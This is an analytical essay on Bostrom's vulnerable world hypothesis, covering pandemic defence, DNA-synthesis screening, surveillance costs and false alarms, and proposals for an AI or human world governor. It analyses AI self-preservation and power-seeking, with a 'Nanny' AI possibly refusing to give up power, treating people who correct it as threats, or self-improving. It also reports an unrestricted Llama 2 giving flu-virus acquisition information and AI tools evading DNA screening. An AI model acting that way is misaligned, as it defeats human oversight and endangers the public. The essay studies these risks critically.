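Like the ozone layer, pandemic defence protects everyone. Its benefits come mainly in a disaster that may not happen, and political support for it is unreliable. In August 2025 the US health department announced that it was winding down 22 mRNA vaccine development projects worth nearly $500 million, although mRNA technology had produced some of the fastest-developed vaccines against COVID-19.

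More money would not solve every case. Bostrom notes that protection may be much harder to develop than the weapon, and that attack may keep its advantage even when technology is fully developed. Nielsen calls the worst cases "dominant recipes for ruin", cheap methods of destruction that are extremely hard to defend against no matter what else people have invented. One example would be a simple way to make a large black hole on Earth, though he finds this implausible. He takes self-replicating machines that consume their surroundings more seriously. The only protection he sees against a dominant recipe is to prevent its development, which brings back all the difficulties of giving up a technology.

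### Changing people's motives

Another remedy is to reduce the number of people who want to destroy civilization, a group Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual". He estimates that halving this group would reduce the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 percent. This is surprising, since halving the number of burglars should roughly halve the number of burglaries.

Bostrom's estimate follows from his uncertainty about how destructive the weapon would be. Suppose a new technology lets an average person kill at least a million people. He treats it as roughly equally likely that this person could kill one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. This starting assumption, or prior, is uniform on a logarithmic scale, so each tenfold increase in destructiveness gets the same probability.

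The more people each attacker can kill, the fewer attackers it takes to devastate civilization. Halving their number prevents devastation only if the full number would have been enough and half would be too few. The weapon's power must therefore fall within a band that is one doubling wide. A doubling is about 0.3 of a tenfold step, and there are about 3.9 such steps between one million deaths and eight billion:

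chance that halving helps ≈ 0.3 / 3.9 ≈ 8 percent

By the same arithmetic, removing 90 percent of the residual would help in about 26 percent of cases, and removing 99 percent in about 51 percent.

Even 8 percent may be generous. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred by any punishment, which comes to over 8,000 people worldwide. His threshold for devastation is the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or about 1.2 billion people, so a weapon that kills a million people per use would need about 1,200 users. Even half of the 8,000 would be more than three times that number, if they all obtained the weapon and succeeded in using it.

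Changing motives looks much more effective if attackers are scarce. In Sotos's model, halving each actor's yearly chance of ending civilization doubles the median survival time, from 39 years to 78 in the most pessimistic case. Bostrom's result differs because he asks whether there are enough willing attackers, while Sotos asks how long it takes for one to act. Changing motives achieves little against thousands of people who already have the weapon and want to use it, but it delays catastrophe considerably if such a person appears only once in several decades.

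Ćirković thinks totalitarianism helps create the apocalyptic residual, so he wants governments to oppose totalitarian movements and deradicalize potential attackers. He offers no data on how well deradicalization works, but he does warn that growing surveillance could itself radicalize people, a risk that advocates of stronger policing have to take into account.

Bostrom sees some value in working on motives while a dangerous technology is still hard to use. If only specialists in one type of laboratory can misuse it, careful screening of job applicants could make a real difference for a few years. Once the technique is easy enough for anyone to use, there is no longer a small group to screen.

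### Restricting materials and information

Nuclear weapons are the best precedent for controlling access. Nine states have them, and as far as anyone knows, no group outside a government ever has. Bostrom gives part of the credit to treaties and other efforts against proliferation, but those efforts were easier because the weapons require materials that are hard to get. Control would have been hopeless in his "easy nukes" scenario, where the ingredients are everywhere.

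Biology lies between these extremes. A laboratory can send a DNA sequence to a synthesis company and receive the physical DNA by post, which gives the company a chance to refuse the order. Bostrom would rather have a few closely monitored providers than let anybody buy a synthesis machine.

In late 2024, Nielsen described the existing checks on DNA synthesis. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry body, did about 80 percent of synthesis and had voluntarily agreed to screen customers and orders. They compared each order with a database of regulated pathogens. If a sequence was too similar to one of the pathogens and the customer didn't have permission, members refused the order and reported it to law enforcement. But the comparison methods were simple and easy to evade, and about a fifth of the market lay outside the consortium.

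Microsoft researchers led by Bruce Wittmann demonstrated one such weakness in *Science* in October 2025. They used AI design tools to rewrite the sequences of dangerous proteins, and screening software often missed the altered versions. They then worked with the software's makers on an update that caught about 97 percent of the versions most likely to remain harmful. The result supports Nielsen's view that screening is a continuing contest over who understands the biology better. Defenders found this weakness first, but missing about 3 percent of those versions is worrying if one success is enough to kill billions.

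Checks on people have gaps too. US institutions that handle dangerous pathogens must vet employees who have access to them. Bostrom says this practice has become more important since 2001, when someone mailed letters containing anthrax and killed five people. He notes that an attacker can look for a country with laxer rules, and that the controls still focus on samples of microbes, although knowledge and equipment are becoming more important. The anthrax case also shows the limits of vetting. The FBI concluded in 2008 that the culprit was Bruce Ivins, an army biodefence researcher who had helped with the investigation. Nielsen observes that the government's defence programme had trained him and given him the material.

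Information is harder to control than materials. Bostrom calls censorship a stopgap at best, because others can rediscover what a government suppresses. US agencies tried and failed to stop the spread of strong encryption developed in the 1970s and 1980s. When scientists debated whether to withhold research on bird flu, the debate may have drawn more attention to the results than ordinary publication would have. Bostrom admits that this record may be misleading, since the public wouldn't hear about successful suppression.

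Dangerous AI presents both problems. Governments can track advanced chips, protect the files that contain a trained model, and require developers to build in safeguards, so that terrorists cannot easily use the most capable systems. Nielsen expects such measures to delay the danger only briefly, because the knowledge needed to build a given model spreads and the cost falls. He cites an exercise by Esvelt's group in which participants asked two versions of Meta's Llama 2 model how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The ordinary version usually refused. A version retrained to remove its restrictions gave some participants nearly all the key information. They might have found it elsewhere, more slowly, and would still have needed laboratory skills that most beginners lack. Restricting AI therefore helps most when combined with controls on the DNA and equipment an attacker would need.

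### Deterrence and stronger states

Deterrence is more useful than the focus on the apocalyptic residual can suggest. Bostrom's list of people who might destroy a city includes extortionists, who have to stay alive and free to collect. A state that shelters a terrorist group also has something to lose. Better ways to trace an attack would make both easier to deter. Nielsen describes a proposal for DNA companies to keep encrypted records of their orders. After a suspicious outbreak, a separate authority could unlock the records to find out who had ordered the sequence.

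Deterrence doesn't work on someone who expects to die or doesn't care about being caught. Urging scientists to be more careful doesn't help either, because the attacker intends the harm. Somebody has to stop such a person before the attack, which is why so many writers turn to the police and intelligence services.

National surveillance can uncover purchases, conversations and travel that reveal a plot, but only within a state's own territory. Bostrom argues that if a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, one country that refused to monitor its citizens closely enough would endanger all the others, even if it refused in order to protect a constitutional right to privacy.

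The police must also understand what they see. Nielsen imagines a nineteenth-century military leader visiting the Manhattan Project in 1945. He could tell from the secrecy and scale that something important was happening, but the physics he knew couldn't explain why anyone would process so much uranium. A security service could likewise watch people make an entirely new weapon without understanding what they were doing.

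Torres makes the more radical claim that states are losing the power to enforce the law at all. Torres's *Nautilus* essay *Omniviolence Is Coming and the World Isn't Ready* (2019) gives the reasoning in more detail. It starts with an example from Benjamin Wittes and Gabriella Blum's book *The Future of Violence*, in which a man tricks women and girls into installing spyware and then blackmails them. The real offender lived in California, and the FBI caught him. He might have escaped punishment if he had lived in a country without the will or the means to prosecute or extradite him.

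Torres expects the same to happen with killing and calls the possible result "omniviolence", a term from the political scientist Daniel Deudney. In the main example, from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, three people write a program, load three trucks with about ten million tiny explosive drones and release them on New York. If a tenth of the drones hit a target, a million people die. Torres infers that if anyone can attack anyone else from anywhere, states can no longer provide the security they owe citizens under Hobbes's social contract, and the world drifts towards a war of all against all.

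If this is right, giving states more power would not solve the problem. But the examples are not enough to establish Torres's view. The blackmailer example shows a gap between legal systems that extradition treaties and joint investigations can narrow. The police would have several chances to stop the drone attack, since somebody has to buy millions of drones, arm them and load them onto trucks. A pathogen that one person could make in a private room would be much better evidence for Torres's view, but how close such a weapon is remains unsettled.

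Bostrom also sees an opposite trend, with states' ability to monitor their citizens growing quickly, at least in the physical world, while encryption makes the digital outlook less clear. The two views are partly compatible, because police could become far better at watching people and still fall behind if their task changed from solving most murders to preventing every plague. To show that states are falling behind, Torres would have to show that the task is growing faster than their powers. But Torres concedes that defence might develop faster than attack and make successful attacks very difficult.

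### Every possible technology, or the likely ones

Bostrom's case is strongest as a claim about every possible technology, because for each weaker remedy he can describe a weapon that would defeat it. Access control would fail against a weapon made from common ingredients. Changing people's motives would fail if one willing attacker remained and the weapon needed only one user. Defensive technology would fail against Nielsen's dominant recipes. Since nobody can rule out all such weapons, the weaker remedies may not always be enough.

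But this standard is so demanding that a governor might fail it too. Bostrom says the success of preventive policing depends on how long the weapon takes to deploy, how visible the preparations are and whether they look different from innocent behaviour. We can therefore imagine a weapon that works too quickly or too quietly for any watcher to stop it. He claims only that intense surveillance combined with strong global governance would be enough for most vulnerabilities. The governor's advantage is that it would cover many more cases than the weaker remedies, and how much this matters depends on how likely the additional cases are.

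Against the weapons that seem most likely, the weaker remedies have a better chance, particularly in combination. A group that wants to start a pandemic has to learn the method, obtain the DNA, do the laboratory work without attracting attention and release something that spreads despite filters and vaccines. If three independent barriers each stop 70 percent of attempts, 2.7 percent of attempts get through all three. That meets the 97 percent standard Sotos's model implies if P is one in 100 million. If P is one in ten million, the standard is 99.7 percent, which would take five such barriers.

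The 70 percent figure is only an illustration, and real barriers are not fully independent. A team that can design a new virus may be able to make one that evades both the DNA database and existing vaccines. Combined remedies are most reliable if they work in different ways, as an air filter and a background check do. Most of Bostrom's objections show that a remedy fails when used alone, but not how well several would work together.

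He recommends starting with such partial measures, including better tracking of biological materials, stricter checks on customers and stronger public health systems, but warns that they cover only some scenarios and might not last. He also imagines a blogger explaining how anyone could use a newly published laboratory result for mass destruction, which might leave governments only hours or days to respond. Filters already in buildings would still help against an airborne germ, but not against a cheap bomb.

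The weight to give such a surprise is a matter of judgment. In his post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Hanson adds that existing institutions may handle extreme scenarios especially badly, citing policymakers' poor response to extreme predictions about nanotechnology. He would prioritize improving governance in general, so that societies gain more of its benefits with fewer drawbacks.

Nielsen takes the possibility of surprise more seriously than Hanson does, but he still looks for gradual improvements, such as taxes on dangerous AI and surveillance that limits the power of those who run it. Von Neumann had already rejected the goal of permanent safety in the essay Nielsen quotes, writing that "the only safety possible is relative" and depends on good judgment from day to day.

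## Working out what powers the governor would need

The governor's job is to stop the attacks that would get past filters, DNA screening and deterrence. Suppose one person decides to make a pathogen at home and tells nobody. To stop such people every time, the governor would need to do five things:

1. See preparations wherever they happen, in kitchens and garages as well as in laboratories.
2. Tell those preparations from harmless acts that look similar.
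3. Intervene before the attack.
4. Do this in every country, including those whose governments object.
5. Prevent anyone from building a rival power that could defeat it or shut it out.

To tell a weapon from an experiment, the governor would need scientific knowledge as well as surveillance. Nielsen's nineteenth-century general could not have understood the Manhattan Project, and a governor that knew less science than the attacker would have the same problem. The governor would have to recognize every workable method of mass destruction before anyone tried it. In effect, it would hold a list of all such methods, which would be extremely dangerous if it leaked.

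How fast the governor must act depends on the weapon. Ordinary detectives might catch a team that needs a year to build a bomb. But Bostrom imagines "very easy nukes", which anyone could make at the kitchen sink in an afternoon. The governor could stop those only with armed forces able to reach any kitchen on Earth within an hour or two.

The need to stop rivals is clearest in Turchin's *Narrow AI Nanny*, which assumes that nobody can make a superintelligence safe. Turchin describes an "AI Police", a worldwide surveillance system that would do what intelligence agencies do now, but without blind spots. It would use more limited AI to control biological and nuclear risks and to stop anyone from building a superintelligence.

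Turchin adds that a would-be ruler must first find out what every opponent can do, or it cannot know that it is ahead. The United States had nuclear superiority in the 1940s, but in 1947 the Soviet Union hinted that the bomb was no longer a secret, which left it unclear how far the Soviet programme had progressed. Turchin also warns that centralized systems often miss threats from their own centre. One example is the army researcher whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters.

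### Why one unwilling state is enough

At Bostrom's figure of one undeterrable person in a million, an unpoliced country of ten million people would have about ten. If a single release of a pathogen can kill billions, those ten could cause a catastrophe despite perfect policing everywhere else. Attackers from other countries could also move there to avoid being policed.

Bostrom compares a country that refuses to monitor its citizens to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. Its neighbours would have grounds for complaint even if the country were admirably governed in every other way.

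This reasoning depends on how far the damage spreads. If each weapon could destroy only one city, a country without surveillance would mainly endanger itself and the places its people could reach. Other states might protect themselves with strict border checks. The governor needs authority over every state only if the damage from one attack can spread across borders on its own, as a plague can, or if the states themselves are the threat.

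Bostrom says that effective global governance would make the problem of weapons held by states trivial to solve. A world authority could order states to dismantle all their nuclear weapons and make its inspections as intrusive as necessary. It could also keep its own nuclear arsenal in case anyone tried to rebuild one. The governor would therefore need military superiority over every state, as well as a police force that reaches into every home.

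### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom illustrates the surveillance the governor would need with a system he calls the "High-tech Panopticon", after an eighteenth-century design for a prison in which a guard could watch any inmate. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI works out what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other clues.

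If something looks suspicious, the system sends the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", where a human "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Someone who ignores repeated warnings may face arrest. People may take off the tag only where there are other adequate sensors, as there are in most buildings and vehicles. Encryption would no longer protect messages, because the authorities could see what people type and what appears on their screens.

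The design has some privacy protections. Software blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them. Both AI and people watch the officers for abuse. In one variation, the system sends an anonymous clip to 100 randomly chosen citizens and alerts the authorities only if at least ten of them think it deserves a closer look. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name "freedom tag" to remind readers of the full range of ways people could use such a system.

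He argues that the Panopticon may soon be affordable. He calculates that at about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 percent of world output. For today's 8.2 billion people, the total would be about $1.15 trillion a year. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) projects 2026 world output at $126.3 trillion at market exchange rates, so the share would be about 0.9 percent. At purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, output is $222.8 trillion and the share is about 0.5 percent.

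The claim now holds on both measures. In 2019, when the paper appeared, it held only at purchasing power parity, where the share was about 0.8 percent. The share was about 1.2 percent at market rates, which are the better guide to the cost of equipment that countries buy abroad. Inflation explains much of the fall since then. By the IMF's growth rates, real output in 2026 is about 19 percent above its 2019 level, so if the price of the system had risen along with other prices, the share would still be about 1.1 percent.

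These differences matter less than the $140 itself, which is an assumption about future prices and has to cover the officers' wages as well as the equipment. Suppose the AI refers each wearer to an officer once a year and each review takes ten minutes. At 2,000 working hours a year, that would require about 680,000 officers. One referral a day would require about 250 million, more than the workforce of the United States. The system is affordable only if the AI does nearly all the sorting without an officer.

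### False alarms

Bostrom thinks that after bombs had destroyed a few major cities, there would probably be strong public support for jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. He also mentions locking up anyone who seems to have more than a 1 percent chance of attempting such an attack. At the 1 percent threshold, that would mean jailing about 99 innocent people for each person who would have attempted one.

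Even a standard that allows a hundred innocent people to be imprisoned for each plotter would be hard to meet. If one person in a million were a plotter, there would be 8,200 plotters among 8.2 billion people. The standard would then allow 820,000 innocent people to be imprisoned, so the system could wrongly flag no more than one person in 10,000. A system that wrongly flagged one in 1,000 would be right about 99.9 percent of innocent people but would still put 8.2 million of them in prison, a thousand for every plotter.

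The limit is tighter than it looks, because the tag would assess each wearer repeatedly. If it made one assessment a day and its errors were independent, it could wrongly flag an innocent person only once in 3.65 million assessments to keep the yearly total at 820,000. The system would also have to catch practically all of the 8,200 plotters if a single success could kill billions. Making it more sensitive would normally produce more false alarms, and its designers would have almost no past cases of such plotters to learn from.

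A second check would help. If the AI wrongly flagged one person in 1,000 and the officers cleared nine out of ten of them, the number of innocent people in prison would fall to 820,000. But the AI would not flag people at random. Vaccine research can look like weapons work, so officers might question the same scientists every week. The officers would also have to clear them quickly without being fooled by an attacker with a good cover story.

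Bostrom suggests milder measures that would do less harm to people suspected by mistake. The authorities could bar suspects from buying dangerous materials instead of jailing them, or require tags only for people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern". Such a list, like the screening of laboratory staff, works best while making the weapon still takes unusual skills or equipment.

### How far surveillance goes today

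Police are already good at finding a known face in a crowd. In London, live facial recognition cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist of about 17,000 people (Reuters, *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty*, 2026). The cameras helped police arrest around 2,500 people between the start of 2024 and May 2026. In the year to September 2025, they scanned more than three million faces and produced ten false alerts, a rate of 0.0003 percent (BBC, *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*).

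That is one false alert for every 300,000 faces, a far lower rate than the one in 10,000 that the governor would need, but the London figure is for a single scan. Cameras that checked everyone on Earth once a day at the same rate would raise about ten million false alerts a year, twelve times the limit. Their task would also be easier than the governor's, since they only have to determine whether two pictures show the same person.

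Results also depend on how many wanted people walk past. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* reports that a trial in Western Australia scanned 905,000 faces and produced 209 alerts, eight of them wrong. British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces at London stations and got a single alert, which was false, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). The false alert rate per face at the stations was about the same as in the rest of London, but either nobody on the watchlist came by or the cameras missed them. A system looking for one plotter in a million would also produce no correct alerts most of the time.

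Facial recognition is less reliable when used to search recorded images. UK police run more than 25,000 of these searches a month, according to New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026). One led police to arrest Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer, in Southampton for a burglary 100 miles away in a city he said he had never visited. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape* adds that police held him for nearly ten hours and officers had compared the images themselves before the arrest. The officers made the same mistake as the software, which is a bad sign for a design that relies on freedom officers to catch errors.

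Following an unknown person from camera to camera is harder still. On 16 November 2026 Hong Kong switched on facial recognition in its public camera network. Eurasia Review's *When AI Cameras Invent A Journey Nobody Took* points out that standard tests measure face matching or tracking by a single camera, so high scores are little evidence that a system can do this task. Software could join genuine clips of two people into one journey that neither of them made. A tag would largely avoid this problem because it stays with its wearer.

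Software that looks for suspicious behaviour is the closest thing to the governor's task, and it is already in use on American roads. An Associated Press investigation published by PBS in November 2025 found that the US Border Patrol uses hidden licence plate readers to watch drivers and sets its own criteria for suspicion. Officers have stopped people for driving on backcountry roads, using a rental car or making short trips to the border region. Flock, which sells plate readers to police, has begun to offer a similar service, as Stanley wrote in *Surveillance Company Flock Now Using AI to Report Us to Police* (2025) for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU).

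Tom's Hardware's *Police reportedly pulling motorists over because AI algorithms deem their driving patterns* describes a later report, from October 2026, in which the ACLU predicts that these algorithms will flag far more innocent people than wrongdoers. The false-alarm arithmetic supports that prediction for any rare crime, and mass murder is much rarer than smuggling. Outsiders would find it hard to measure the error rate of the Border Patrol's system. Former officials told the Associated Press that the agency had even proposed dropping charges to avoid revealing details of the system.

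Even reading a number plate can go wrong. Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over* (2026) describes how police in Arkansas held a couple at gunpoint, with their baby alone in the car, after a camera misread their plate.

AI is also making it much easier to use information that governments already have or can buy. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, refused to let the US military use his company's models for mass domestic surveillance. His *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) explains that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. AI can automatically combine these scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life, on a huge scale.

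Complex Systems' *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely* reports that the US Treasury's financial crime unit receives about four million suspicious activity reports a year and reads almost none of them. An AI could read them all. But to find a home-made pathogen, a governor would have to see what people do inside their homes, which bank records, number plates and faces in the street would not show.

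### Whether the governor could stick to mass destruction

The governor would have to see almost everything, use force almost anywhere and overrule any state on matters of mass destruction. It would not need to set taxes, run schools or choose national leaders, so "nearly omnipotent" is a fair description of how far its power would reach but exaggerates how many subjects it would cover.

Bostrom's argument supports the ability to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, and to settle disputes between states where failure would devastate civilization. It does not require a world authority that can make states cooperate on many other issues. It supports additional powers only as far as they help create these abilities.

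That exception could be very broad. Nearly everyone condemns releasing a plague, but far fewer would condemn taking off a tag for an evening, doing biology in a garage or training a powerful AI model. The governor would have to control all of these because they could hide an attack or create a rival. It could honestly claim a mandate from almost everyone to prevent mass murder, but not for most of the rules it enforced day to day.

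The argument that the Panopticon is affordable also favors a broad mandate. Bostrom suggests that it might save money overall, because it could nearly eliminate many forms of crime and reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. But those savings would come only if the authorities also used it against ordinary crime. A governor that dealt only with mass destruction would see every beating and rape and do nothing. It is hard to call such a governor benevolent, so benevolence would itself be a reason to expand the mandate.

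Human agencies have often extended surveillance beyond its original purpose. The Border Patrol created its plate-reader system to catch smugglers near the border but now uses it to watch traffic around Chicago and Detroit, according to the San Antonio Observer's *Border Patrol Tracking Drivers With 'Suspicious' Travel Patterns*. US immigration agents run about a million queries a year on the bank reports that Complex Systems describes. Stanley notes that they also use local police plate readers in the mass deportation campaign. In May 2026, London police used live facial recognition at a protest for the first time. They told Reuters that they had intelligence of a possible threat and that the cameras were on the approaches to the march, not on its route.

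Stanley (2025), in *Flock's Aggressive Expansions Go Far Beyond Simple Driver Surveillance*, claims that mass surveillance always grows beyond the uses that first justified it. These cases can't prove that it always does, and some limits have held at least for a while. Biometric Update reports that Essex Police paused live facial recognition in March 2026 over concerns about accuracy and bias, and resumed planning for its use only after revising its procedures. A month later the High Court ruled that the London force's policy put sufficient legal constraints on its cameras. But courts and regulators can overrule police forces, and nothing would be able to overrule the governor.

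One option is to build the surveillance system in advance and leave most of it switched off until a threat appears. The system would then miss whatever an attacker had prepared before it was switched on. Bostrom admits that this option would also carry a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", since whoever controlled the system could use it to impose totalitarian rule. He hopes that "structured transparency" could reduce the risk of abuse by requiring several independent parties' permission to run the system and showing each official only the information they needed. He sees no fundamental technical barrier to this, but leaves open how likely it is to work in practice.

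Giving independent parties a veto over the governor would make it safer for everyone else, but attackers could bribe or threaten one of them to keep it switched off. An AI governor might offer privacy without such a veto if it watched everything and reported only attacks. Yudkowsky's Sysop comes close to this, but it would stop every assault as well as every massacre, a far wider mandate than Bostrom's argument supports.

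## Deciding whether the governor would have to be an AI

A government, a machine, or a government that relies on machines could hold the powers the governor needs. They differ in what they could stop and in whom the rest of the world would have to trust.

| Candidate | What it could stop | Whom everyone would have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Human world government | State weapons programmes, and plots that its police find in time | Its leaders, all their successors and a very large staff |
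| One dominant state | The same, as far as its inspectors and armed forces can reach | The rulers of that state, who answer at best to their own citizens |
| A state with AI police | Plots anywhere that resemble known methods | The state's rulers and the people who run the AI |
| Moderately superhuman AI with a fixed term | Nearly all human plots, including new methods | Its makers, and the AI's understanding of its goals |
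| Balance of many AIs | Any attacker the other AIs notice in time | Most of the AIs and their owners |
| Superintelligence with full authority | Almost anything that is physically possible to stop | Its makers at the start, and the AI itself from then on |

Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, classify proposals for protecting the world from dangerous AI as local or global. Local solutions make one AI safe, while global solutions ensure that no AI anywhere is dangerous. The global solutions fall into four groups: no advanced AI, one AI that prevents any others, a net of many AIs that police each other, and AI systems that include people, for example through brain implants or computer copies of human minds. Including people may not help for long, because a more powerful AI could emerge inside such a system and no longer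 need the human parts.

They write about AI rather than terrorism, but the governor would have to deal with both. Even a world that banned advanced AI would need a strong human authority to enforce the ban. They imagine a UN agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, but with the power to use force against illegal laboratories. It would in effect be a world government with a single task. They reject a ban because the world would lose the benefits of AI and because the pressure to build it is so strong.

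### Human rulers

A human world government could deal with weapons held by states, but it would have much more trouble with one person working at home, because it would need so many people to do the watching.

Those watchers would be a danger themselves. At Bostrom's figure of one undeterrable person in a million, the 680,000 officers needed to review each person once a year in a High-tech Panopticon would have about an even chance of including at least one. The 250 million needed for daily reviews would include about 250. Vetting would lower these numbers, but a single insider who knew what the system could not detect might be enough to cause mass destruction.

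A dominant state would have the same problem, and most of humanity would have no say in who ruled it. Turchin expects a state that took over the world would more likely be pursuing nationalist or sectarian aims than trying to prevent a catastrophe.

### Goertzel's AI Nanny

Goertzel's *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011) makes the fullest case for a machine governor with a limited term. Goertzel, who describes himself as a rebel who hates bosses, makes this case reluctantly. He compares the Nanny to government, which he also finds offensive but necessary.

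The Nanny would have general intelligence somewhat above the human level and connections to surveillance systems online and in the physical world. It would control a huge number of robots and have links to robot factories, self-driving cars and automated buildings. Its makers would program it with explicit goals, and it would choose the actions that it calculated would best achieve them. The goals are:

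- to avoid changing its own goals;
- to avoid increasing its intelligence rapidly;
- to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years;
- to help abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of ordinary goods such as food and housing;
- to prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals;
- to avoid actions whose results a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them beforehand;
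- to stay open to suggestions from thoughtful people that it is misinterpreting its goals.

"Somewhat above" understates the gap, which Goertzel suggests is like the one between humans and apes. Turchin and colleagues therefore count the Nanny as a form of superintelligence that would be as hard to control as any other. The gap also makes the last goal less reassuring, since an AI that far above humans might seldom change its plans on their advice. The goal about majorities doesn't protect minorities, and the Nanny itself would judge what people would have opposed.

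The mandate also includes medicine and the economy, so it is much wider than preventing mass destruction. When its term ended, the Nanny would hand control to another AI rather than back to people.

Goertzel bases his argument on five premises:

1. Halting the rapid advance of technology is impracticable.
2. As technology advances, individuals and groups can do more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
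3. People will become less and less able to monitor technology worldwide and prevent disasters.
4. Building a Nanny is significantly easier than building an AI that would very probably bring about a good Singularity.
5. A permanent or very long restriction on new technology is undesirable.

Goertzel calls the last premise a value judgment and the others likely but uncertain. The value judgment is the reason for the time limit, but in *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (2012) he also allows for a Nanny that would hold off the Singularity forever.

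The fourth premise is the most disputed. Turchin and colleagues cite an objection from the AI safety researchers Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who argued that making a Nanny safe would require solving almost all the safety problems of a self-improving AI. Goertzel found it implausible that a Nanny would be the harder project, because a self-improving AI must keep its goals intact while it repeatedly redesigns itself. A Nanny that barely changes would avoid that difficulty, but its makers would still have to give it the right goals at the start, and a mistake could be just as disastrous.

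All five premises could be true without the world needing a Nanny, because people who cannot monitor technology unaided might manage with AI tools much less intelligent than a Nanny. The fourth premise does not cover easier alternatives like these, since it compares the Nanny only with something harder to build.

Goertzel also answered many objections. He thought people could build a Nanny in a couple of decades with an effort like the Manhattan Project. If someone tried to secretly build something smarter, he expected the Nanny to cope, much as a clever and friendly person has little trouble supervising a room full of chimpanzees. He accepted that nobody could specify the goals perfectly, and that the Nanny might misinterpret even its instruction to be open-minded. He wrote only "Oops" in answer to the question of what would happen if someone noticed a fatal flaw just after the Nanny took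 charge.

Goertzel expected the first general AI to have explicit goals that its makers could set, but he admitted that turning an AI into a Nanny might be harder if its makers poorly understood its inner workings. That concession has become more important because today's leading systems are neural networks that learn from data, and their developers only partly understand how they work.

### Whether power would corrupt an AI

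Critics asked Goertzel why the Nanny would not make itself a dictator. He replied that "power corrupts" is about human psychology and is not a law for all intelligent systems. He saw no reason for an AI designed to pursue certain goals to replace those goals with selfish ones.

A reader of Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Singletons Rule OK* feared that any ruler of the world would be subject to Lord Acton's remark that power tends to corrupt. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that "Acton is for humans" and that leaving human corruptibility out of an AI would be easy. He had made a similar argument in 2001. He added that it would not be simple to trust the people who set up the AI or to work out how to make it friendly.

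This is a good answer to the claim that any mind must become greedy once it rules, though an AI without greed could still have bad goals. An AI may also have human failings that nobody meant to give it. Today's language models learn from human writing, much of it about ambition and deceit, and they may pick up some of the behaviour it describes.

Goertzel's reply to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro is less convincing. Omohundro had argued that AI systems would tend to seek resources and power whatever their final goals. Goertzel called the arguments "mainly evolutionary" and thought they applied to an AI competing for survival against others of similar strength, which the Nanny would not have to do.

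Only part of Omohundro's argument depends on competitors. The argument draws on standard microeconomic theory, as Sotala and Yampolskiy explain in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015). An agent that breaks certain rules of rational choice has weaknesses that other agents can exploit, but this matters little if it has no serious rivals. Extra resources, however, are useful for almost any goal, even to an agent with no rivals. Staying in operation is useful too, because an AI can do nothing more for its goals after someone switches it off.

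Goertzel's Nanny has to abolish disease and scarcity, and it could always use more energy and computers to do so. Goertzel also wants it to stay smarter and more powerful than any human for 200 years and to prevent technologies that threaten its work, so its goals include much of the behaviour that Omohundro predicted. The Nanny would already hold most of the world's power, so the greater danger is that it would refuse to give that power up, or would treat people who tried to correct it as a threat.

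Sotala and Yampolskiy add that such systems would try to improve themselves even if their designers did not intend it. The Nanny's ban on rapid self-improvement would have to overcome that tendency for two centuries.

### Police with narrow AI

Turchin proposes a less intelligent system because he thinks any superintelligent Nanny would raise the same control problems. He describes a contradiction. General AI must exist, because worldwide control with powerful AI may be the only way to prevent other catastrophes, such as engineered plagues. But it must also not exist, because nobody knows how to make it safe.

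He considers three ways around this. AI could be an extension of its human users with no aims of its own, it could be based on a copy of a human mind, or it could lack general intelligence. His "AI police" take the third approach. They would use narrow AI, which handles only certain kinds of task but can make up for its limited intelligence with enormous amounts of data. His historical example is the machine Alan Turing designed to break the German Enigma cipher, which gave the Allies a great advantage in the Second World War even though it could only test possible solutions to a code.

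Turchin and colleagues describe four levels of Nanny. The simplest is a surveillance system with little intelligence that enforces a ban on self-improving AI. Above it are a large AI that relies mainly on stored knowledge and a net of narrow AIs that act as police. Goertzel's version is the most intelligent. Turchin and colleagues hope for a middle path in which the system is clever enough to control dangerous research but people can still control it.

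Recognizing new weapons is the hardest part. Narrow AI could learn to spot purchases and laboratory work that resemble known methods, but someone using a new method might look harmless. Turchin concedes that a world government without more advanced AI might fail to foresee future dangers, and that building more advanced AI would bring back the control problem. When he wrote, narrow AI was progressing faster than general AI. The leading systems are now general-purpose models, so a state that wanted AI police would probably start with one of those and try to restrict it.

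If the AI has no aims of its own, the outcome depends on the aims of the people in charge. Turchin thinks the intelligence service of a nuclear superpower would be the most likely to build such a system, and warns that corrupt officials could use it for private gain. He would much prefer all countries to support a UN committee for the prevention of global risks, though he thinks the committee would need AI police too. His preferred governor is therefore a human institution with AI tools, a possibility missing from the claim that only a friendly AI could govern.

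### A balance of many AIs

If a net of many AIs governed, nobody would have to trust a single ruler. Turchin and colleagues compare such a net to the immune system, because its members together would be more intelligent than any one AI that turned against them. The members would also have different goals, so a mistake in one AI's goals would not decide everyone's future. But the AIs might go to war with each other, or one might become a dictator. A single member could also act too quickly for the others to stop it, for example by releasing a deadly virus.

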